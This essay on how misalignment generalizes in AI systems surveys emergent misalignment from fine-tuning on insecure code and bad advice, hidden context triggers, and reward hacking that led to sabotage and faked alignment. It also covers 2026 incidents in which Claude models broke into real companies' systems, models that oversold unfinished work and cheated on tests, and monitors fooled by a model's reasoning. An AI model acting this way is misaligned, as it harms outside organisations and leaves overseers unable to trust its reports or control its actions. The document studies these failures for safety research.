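Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of a goal generalizing wrongly. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, in which it starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it to random places in new levels, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

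Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Seeking yellow things and seeking lines had brought the same reward in training, so nobody could have predicted this preference from the reward alone.

The coin agents improved greatly when 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. Another remedy is to change the training objective. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so an agent can do well despite failing on rare levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that minimizes the agent's worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between its score and the best possible one. The paper proves that a wrong goal can survive ordinary training but not this kind. Existing regret-based methods did better in simple grid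 worlds, though they didn't always find the ideal behaviour. Both remedies need some training levels where the coin isn't at the end.

These experiments support one step in the case against systematic models, since the agents kept their skills in new levels but lost the intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving such an agent's model of the world could make the problem worse. But the coin agent only played CoinRun, so its behaviour doesn't show whether a bad aim would spread from one kind of task to an unrelated one.

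### From insecure code to robbing banks

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to behave badly on one task can also behave badly on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck and what it would do as ruler of the world.

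The model fine-tuned on insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which uses the experiment in an argument about honesty, puts the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks at about 20%, up from zero. So even in the best-known case, about four in five answers were not misaligned. The original study found no such effect when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

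The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. With a stricter definition of misalignment and 44 test questions, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, and a model trained on subtly wrong health advice did so 61.5% of the time. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

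To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into features people can often label. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better. The increase in this feature's activity alone distinguished every model trained on wrong answers from every model trained on right ones.

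Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so training on insecure code strengthens the villain character, including its other habits. OpenAI's later study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some other features weaken at the same time, and that reactivating some of these can also restore good behaviour.

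A single feature influences answers about money, medicine and politics, which looks like a systematic mechanism, but its effects were uneven. Models trained on wrong maths or science answers ranked job applicants' résumés wrongly in 47% to 67% of tests, while those trained on wrong health or car advice did so in at most 1%. The insecure-code model was less misaligned overall than the others but more likely to mention a desire for control.

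### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes misaligned on other subjects too, instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model answered about 60% of medical questions badly and about 40% of general questions in a misaligned way. When the training data also included enough good advice on other subjects to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

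The researchers trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine by adding a penalty for answering other questions differently from the original model. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A network can therefore learn the narrow lesson without the broad one, so the researchers could compare the two.

They compared efficiency first. Fine-tuning makes a change to the network, and the researchers scaled each change up and down to see how well the model predicted the training answers at each size. The broad change achieved better predictions with a smaller alteration to the network. To compare stability, they mixed random noise into each change using the formula

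x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where x is the learned change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The same amount of noise damaged the narrow solution more in every set-up. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models also went back to being broadly misaligned.

It is less obvious why the broad solution should fit the *medical* examples better. One possibility is that the narrow model must distinguish medical questions from others, and training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the narrow model gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 98 questions out of 100, but misclassifies the other two as non-medical and gives it only 0.01. The usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability, then averages about 0.20. A broadly misaligned model that gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85 every time averages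 about 0.16, so it scores better although it is usually less confident. However, language models recognise medical questions very easily, so such mistakes should be rare, which weakens this explanation.

This is some of the best available evidence for fearing systematic models. Training produced the broad solution because it was simpler to reach and harder to dislodge. Ngo similarly expects simplicity to drive value systematization, although that is a different process. But Soligo and colleagues warn that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a new model will generalize. Such predictions are badly needed, because experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

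### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many accidentally reward models for cheating. A model that should write a working program may instead make the tests report success, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in coding environments that the company used to train real models. After their model learned about possible hacks and began to use them for reward, it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share the aims of its training. Later safety training on conversations made it behave well in some contexts but not in others.

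These results are more worrying than suggestions about bank robbery, because sabotage is closer to what a dangerous agent would do. They are also less consistent. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems was more likely to deceive people and undermine oversight, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result with openly available models have produced plenty of cheating, but much less misbehaviour elsewhere, sometimes almost none. In one set of experiments with many different kinds of hack, the models seemed to learn a collection of tricks rather than a general tendency to cheat. As we would expect of patchy models, they often failed to look for a hack in an unfamiliar environment, even when an easy one was available.

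### How far the misbehaviour reaches

The strongest evidence against an even spread comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned models on harmful data, asked them 822 questions that people had put to chatbots, and had another model score how evil each answer was. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each question was from the harmful data. Two prompts counted as close if they produced similar internal activity in the original model, whether or not a person would think them similar.

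Answers tended to be less evil the further the question was from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the ranking by distance exactly reversed the ranking by evil. Models without the harmful training showed almost no such pattern. The figure may somewhat overstate the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of questions at similar distances and reported the network layer that gave the best result. However, the pattern held across many layers.

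The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the substance. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the models had learned a general moral lesson from the examples, the format should have mattered less.

Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, so removing one direction could repair several models. Li and colleagues found a shared direction only among datasets of a similar form. In one model family, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code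 direction from the medical model, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 4% to 15%. Removing the medical direction instead reduced the rate to about 1%.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply a switch to an evil character. When they told ordinary models to act evil, how evil the answers were had no consistent relation to distance from the training data. This counts against an evil character that appears equally in all settings, but it doesn't rule out all of Wang and colleagues' account, because fine-tuning could strengthen a toxic persona that then appears more readily on questions like the ones in training.

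Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found a broad but uneven spread, and could partly predict it. The models' internal activity on a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how well they later answered it. The researchers also varied the pace of training, but found no way to teach the narrow task equally well with less spread, which fits Soligo and colleagues' result. The general lesson may be hard to avoid, even if it applies more strongly in some settings than in others.

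### Eight kinds of bad behaviour

Most of these studies reduce misalignment to a single rate, which can conceal what has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately in eight openly available models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training. For each behaviour they calculated

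Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. If a model deceived people in 60% of tests before and 80% after, Δ would be 0.5, because deception had grown by half of the room it had left to grow. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Flattery | Dangerous content | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
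|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive but hardly more flattering. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on the usual short test, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. The overall rate is a fair guide to how much has gone wrong in a model but a poor guide to which behaviours have changed.

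Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. Deception was common before fine-tuning, so a modest rise produces a large Δ. Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because the fine-tuning method applied to less of its unusual architecture. Ministral-3-14B also lost some general ability, which could account for part of its score.

The two newest models were the least affected, and the effect had no clear relation to model size. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that misalignment grew with size among models in the GPT-4o family that were large enough to answer coherently. Their comparison isolates size better because the models otherwise had much the same training, but it covers only one older family. These results don't yet show that more capable models apply bad lessons more widely.

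### Clean tests and hidden triggers

Fine-tuning on good data can reduce the damage but may not remove it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked almost as well. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass the usual tests after this kind of fine-tuning and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data.

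In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations. Fewer than 1 in 200 answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but this rose to a quarter when the researchers asked the model to format its answer as Python text. Some of this misbehaviour remained even after later training on 10,000 examples of good conduct.

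This kind of model would be very hard to inspect. A reminder of fish can bring out bad answers on subjects unrelated to poison, but the bad conduct is confined to contexts that an inspector has no particular reason to test. It spreads unevenly because the model learned in training when to misbehave as well as how.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust quick repairs. The researchers trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. The apparent resistance came from the difference in length, though the study did reproduce emergent misalignment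 itself. It covers one model and mostly one dataset.

### Whether good conduct spreads as readily

Safety training often fails to carry over between requests that mean the same thing. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* describes systems that were more vulnerable to a harmful request when its structure changed, for example when it came in several messages or images instead of one. The paper links this to known weaknesses in languages with little training text. Understanding the meaning of one version should be enough to guard against the others, so these failures suggest that the systems had learned to refuse particular forms of request. These systems are now old, and newer ones may do better. The failures still resemble what Li and colleagues found when they rewrote advice as code. In both cases, what a system had learned carried over less well when the form changed but the content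 stayed the same.

More recent studies show that good conduct can spread too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. The model did better on a range of alignment tests outside health than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. On one set of alignment questions, it scored 98.3% and the other model scored 94.0%. Some of the improvements could have been due to chance. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that had learned only to be helpful. Fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour, chosen to fit a written constitution, also made it safer in areas of safety that the examples didn't cover.

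Nobody has fairly compared how good and bad conduct spread. A well-behaved model has little room to improve on most tests but a lot of room to get worse, so equal changes inside the network could produce very unequal changes in score. Tests of good conduct also mostly measure whether a model avoids harm in new areas, which is easier than behaving well when somebody is trying to make it misbehave. Good conduct can clearly spread from a narrow lesson, but it is much less clear that it spreads as far as bad conduct or lasts as well.

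### More unified models may spread lessons further

A bad aim spreads unevenly in today's models, but it might spread evenly in more systematic ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Researchers trained a model to cheat for reward while it played a role, such as a competitor or a playful mentor. Normally, much of the cheating stayed within the role. In a second version, they first trained the model to respond in the role just as it would without one, using 8,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to cheating. Cheating learned in the role then spread much further. A measure of how far the cheating stayed confined to the role fell in all nine conditions they tried, including from 34.6 points to 2.0 for the competitor.

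Making the model more consistent across contexts therefore made it carry a bad lesson from one context to another. This is close to a direct test of the fear about systematic models, and the result supports that fear. It also supports the case for predictable models, because a model this unified would presumably carry over a good lesson too, and an inspector who tested it without the role would be more likely to discover the cheating.

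These findings weaken the case that patchy models are less dangerous. Current models are patchy enough that a bad lesson has less effect in settings less like the training, as people who make that case would expect. But the lesson still affected answers to questions that no developer would have connected with the training, and in the fish-recipe model patchiness mainly helped the misbehaviour go undetected in tests. Carlsmith and others want only some parts of a model to be systematic, so that a refusal to do harm spreads everywhere while other aims stay within their tasks. However, whatever makes the refusal spread may also spread the other aims.

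None of these studies shows a model that took a single goal from one setting and pursued it in all the others. A model that recommends bank robbery, praises Nazis and gives bad medical advice is broadly bad, but those answers don't form a plan. Soligo and colleagues think emergent misalignment isn't very worrying in itself, because it is obvious and involves neither deception nor independent action. They worry more about other surprising generalizations that nobody has noticed yet. Sabotage that develops from reward hacking is closer to the pursuit of a goal, but it is also the result that others have found hardest to reproduce.

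An experiment could combine the coin game with the persona study. Researchers would make several copies of one model, some more unified across contexts than others, and repeat this with larger and smaller models. Each copy would learn one kind of office work, such as booking travel. In training, two aims would always earn the same reward, perhaps serving the traveller and spending the whole budget. The researchers would then test each copy on unrelated work where the two aims conflict, such as ordering laboratory supplies. Other copies would train on examples of the same length and form, but in these jobs the two aims would sometimes differ and only serving the traveller would earn the reward.

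If the more unified copies tried to spend the whole budget even on jobs very unlike booking travel, people who fear systematic models would be right about the danger. If a concern for the customer spread just as far, there would also be an equally powerful remedy. The defenders of patchy models would have the better case if the wrong aim weakened in all the copies, including the largest and most unified, as the jobs became less like booking travel. But the researchers would also have to put reminders of the original training in some of the new jobs, such as a boarding pass attached to an order for laboratory supplies.

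## Which failures are worse and harder to catch, consistent or erratic ones?

Suppose the pump firm handles a million invoices a year, and either of its two agents would wrongly pay about 1,000 of them. The patchy agent fails at random, while the systematic agent fails only on bills for goods that haven't arrived, which make up one invoice in 1,000, and it pays every one of those. The firm can't tell from its total losses which agent it has.

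The firm runs 1,000 tests before it puts either agent to work. The patchy agent passes them all with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the firm has about a 63% chance of catching a failure. That chance is the same for the systematic agent if the firm picks its test invoices at random from those it will really receive, because each has one chance in 1,000 of being a bill for missing goods. The agents differ when the tests are not a random sample. A tester who thinks of late deliveries can expose the systematic agent with one test, but no number of tests will expose it if she takes every invoice from old records in which the goods always arrived first.

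With the patchy agent, more tests always help. Running 3,000 would raise the chance of catching a failure to 95%. Even a clean run of 1,000 is useful evidence, because an agent with a failure rate above 0.3% would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. A clean run by the systematic agent is good evidence about the kinds of invoice tested but no evidence about other kinds.

An engineer can also reproduce the systematic agent's fault by running the same invoice again, and so check that a repair has worked. The patchy agent will probably pass the second time, so she would need tens of thousands of tests to show that a repair had halved its failure rate. Real patchy agents are less random, because their mistakes depend on cues such as letterheads, so some of their failures would recur on the same invoice.

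### Failures that arrive together

If every bad payment costs €500, the two agents do equal damage in an average year. But suppose the firm runs out of cash if it makes more than 50 bad payments in a week. The patchy agent makes about 19 a week and will practically never reach 50. The systematic agent's bad payments come when ships are late, so one port strike could cause all 1,000 in the same week. If the damage grows with the square of the number of failures in a week, that week does 52 times as much damage as the same failures spread evenly over the year. Running copies of the agent in several branches wouldn't help, because they would all fail on the same invoices.

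Erratic failures can be worse than consistent ones when the first failure does nearly all the harm. Suppose an AI agent can leak a firm's bank password, and a second leak adds little to the damage. An agent that leaks it at random a few times a year does the damage almost every year. An agent that leaks it only during port strikes, which happen one year in ten, does no damage in the other nine. An AI takeover is similar because it would only have to succeed once, though an AI with patchy skills would be less likely to succeed even once.

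### Tests that the agent recognises

A random failure is as likely in a test as anywhere else, but a systematic agent might have a rule that treats tests differently. Suppose an agent pays bills for missing goods unless it recognises a test, in which case it holds them, and the firm tests it with 20 such bills. The firm has an 88% chance of catching the agent if it recognises 90% of tests, but an 18% chance if it recognises 99%.

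An agent could behave this way without planning to deceive anyone. It might have learned caution in simulated offices but never learned to apply it in real ones. In either case, testing more situations helps little unless the tests also become harder to distinguish from real use. Models can also mistake real use for a test, as several did in 2026 when they took real computer systems for part of one.

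### Four exercises that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and examined the first three closely. In all four, a model was working alone on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

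| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then got into a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, took user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
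| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after it had accidentally made its own task impossible | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic treated the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have believed that their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done.

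### Accident, recklessness or pursuit of a goal

The connection to the internet was an accident, but what the models did with it is harder to excuse. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed a moment just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the network was real. The model remarked that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If it had simply misunderstood the situation, it should have gone ahead less often as the evidence improved.

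The evidence against a lasting goal is also fairly strong. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its broken task eight times, but a fault in the test software stopped it. Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to give up without penalty. Once its target had shut down, the model took the offer within four turns every time. A model that wanted access to outside computers for its own purposes would have had a reason to refuse. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, but in only 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and in none when the operator prohibited it.

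Recklessness therefore seems the best description, though the behaviour partly resembled the pursuit of a goal. The models kept working towards the answer to the exercise throughout runs of 10 to 34 hours. Their restraint was much less consistent. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. It pursued the task more systematically than it respected the limits, which is the reverse of what Carlsmith and others recommend.

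Erratic restraint can still do some good. When Anthropic replayed the point where the research model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But if whatever made it continue once would make it continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

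The failures were far from random. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional one. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. At a rate of 82%, two runs would reveal the fault 97% of the time. Anthropic missed it before release because none of its tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real.

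These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that concluded they were in a simulation were also correct in these tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how either would act in a situation it took to be real.

The same difficulty arose in a separate case, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*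 (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A model that suspects a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real seems to be at stake, so testers can't simply adjust their results for this awareness.

### A jumble of motivations

Most misbehaviour is much less dramatic. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported problems from his own work, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large or hard-to-check tasks, the models oversold their results, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. On very difficult tasks, they often cheated without making that clear.

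Greenblatt suspects that the models seek the appearance of success, and that much of this behaviour comes from a "kludge of motivations" that worked well in training, which is close to what shard theory predicts. He does not attribute it to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, but he still thinks the problem would be existentially catastrophic if nobody solved it. People may soon have to rely on AI for safety research that they can't easily check, and models that make poor work look good would be least reliable there. He also fears that models could come to pursue apparent success over longer periods and by more drastic means.

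His account gives reason to doubt that a patchy model fails at random. The models typically skipped the harder parts of a task, where mistakes were more likely and a program couldn't easily check the work. Many unrelated habits can bias a model in the same way if training rewarded each of them for making work look finished. An inspector who samples the work at random will then find fewer faults than if they were evenly spread, because many of them are in places where faults are hard to see.

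A second copy of the model can help as a reviewer, but Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded it that the work was done, even when he had told it to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had achieved more. But a model that had stopped early would usually admit it at once if he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, whereas a scheming model would presumably keep hiding it.

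These are one researcher's impressions, and he used the models in unusually demanding ways, often for long periods with no human involvement. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is. If so, the erratic failures that remain will be the ones people find hardest to catch.

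### Why the risk might be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates misalignment that is pervasive in a model from misalignment that depends on context. It rates severe, undiscovered pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, and the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment as low. As with the invoices, a pervasive fault would appear in almost any set of tests, whereas a fault confined to certain contexts appears only if a test happens to include one of them. The report lists as a limitation that context-dependent faults may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

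Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this reasoning for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

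If METR is right, the low risk is poor evidence for either side, because models' limited ability protects people regardless of the models' motives. That protection would last only until models improve.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Companies increasingly use one AI model to watch another, which works badly if both make the same mistakes. Suppose the pump firm has a second agent check the first, and each is right about 90% of invoices. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about 1% of invoices and they would agree on 82%, counting the 81% that both get right. Researchers measure how far real agreement exceeds this by

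k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agents agreed on 91% of invoices, k would be 0.5, and both would be wrong on 5.5% of them. The checker would then miss 55% of the first agent's mistakes instead of 10%, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. They applied it to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for chance agreement. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

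They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

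Goel and colleagues tested models that are now old and found correlations without establishing their cause. But their results suggest that failures can also be consistent across models. Two models could each be a bag of heuristics and still fail together, perhaps because they learned the same heuristics from similar data. A firm that used several such models to check one another would then catch fewer mistakes than if the models failed independently.

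A persuasive model can cause a similar problem. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which used Opus 4.8, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Other monitors that could block actions as they happened would have done better.

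### What incident records could settle

People who fear systematic models can point out that Mythos 5 pursued one objective for hours and interpreted the evidence to fit it. They can add that it may have carried over a rule from training. Many training environments are simulations, and in a small fraction of training episodes the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying it was in one. Anthropic suggests that its models may be biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, a rule that was harmless in training caused real damage outside it, as the coin agent's did. On this view, a model with a lasting misaligned goal would pursue it just as persistently.

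Defenders of patchy models can answer that no such goal appeared. The models pursued the tasks people had given them and mostly gave up when they had a clear way out. Hägele and colleagues describe a model that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The incidents resemble industrial accidents in that no person or model seems to have wanted the outcome. But the models in these incidents stayed focused on their tasks, and their failures recurred too reliably to be random mistakes.

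People who favour predictable models would emphasise that reliability. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could reproduce the fault, measure it and add it to its standard tests. It also found that extra training on examples of appropriate restraint, such as accepting that a task is impossible, reduced biased reasoning. But it learned what to look for only after the models had harmed outsiders.

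Better records of incidents could separate these readings, because an accident, recklessness and a lasting goal should leave different patterns.

| What to record | Accident | Recklessness | Lasting misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to clear signs that the harm is real | Stops | Often continues | Continues if the goal is worth it, perhaps secretly |
| Response to a way out of an impossible task | Takes it | Usually takes it | Refuses if continuing serves the goal |
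| Unsanctioned actions across unrelated tasks | Have little in common | Serve whichever task is at hand | Serve the same end |

The Claude incidents fit the middle column in the first two rows. The third row matters most for goal coherence, and four hacking exercises aren't enough to fill it in. Investigators would need to collect incidents from many kinds of work and record what each unsanctioned action achieved beyond the task. METR (2026) has started by plotting incidents according to how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and how deceptive it was. Recklessness should produce incidents with a lot of overreach and little deception, and the overselling Greenblatt describes should produce the reverse. A cluster of incidents high on both would be a much stronger sign of a misaligned goal.

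The records should also cover groups of agents. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, mentions an attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided anything so severe partly through luck. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of that attack, none of its released models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed rewards did in 38% of runs. With so many agents involved, investigators could ask whether each went wrong separately or all followed the same rule.

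Above all, the records need to include how many runs gave the model a chance to fail. The institute's figure of nine runs in 43 is a rate that other testers can try to reproduce. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four, but most of those runs probably never gave a model the chance to reach a real system. Seven failures in ten such chances would suggest a consistent fault, while seven in 100,000 would suggest a rare slip.
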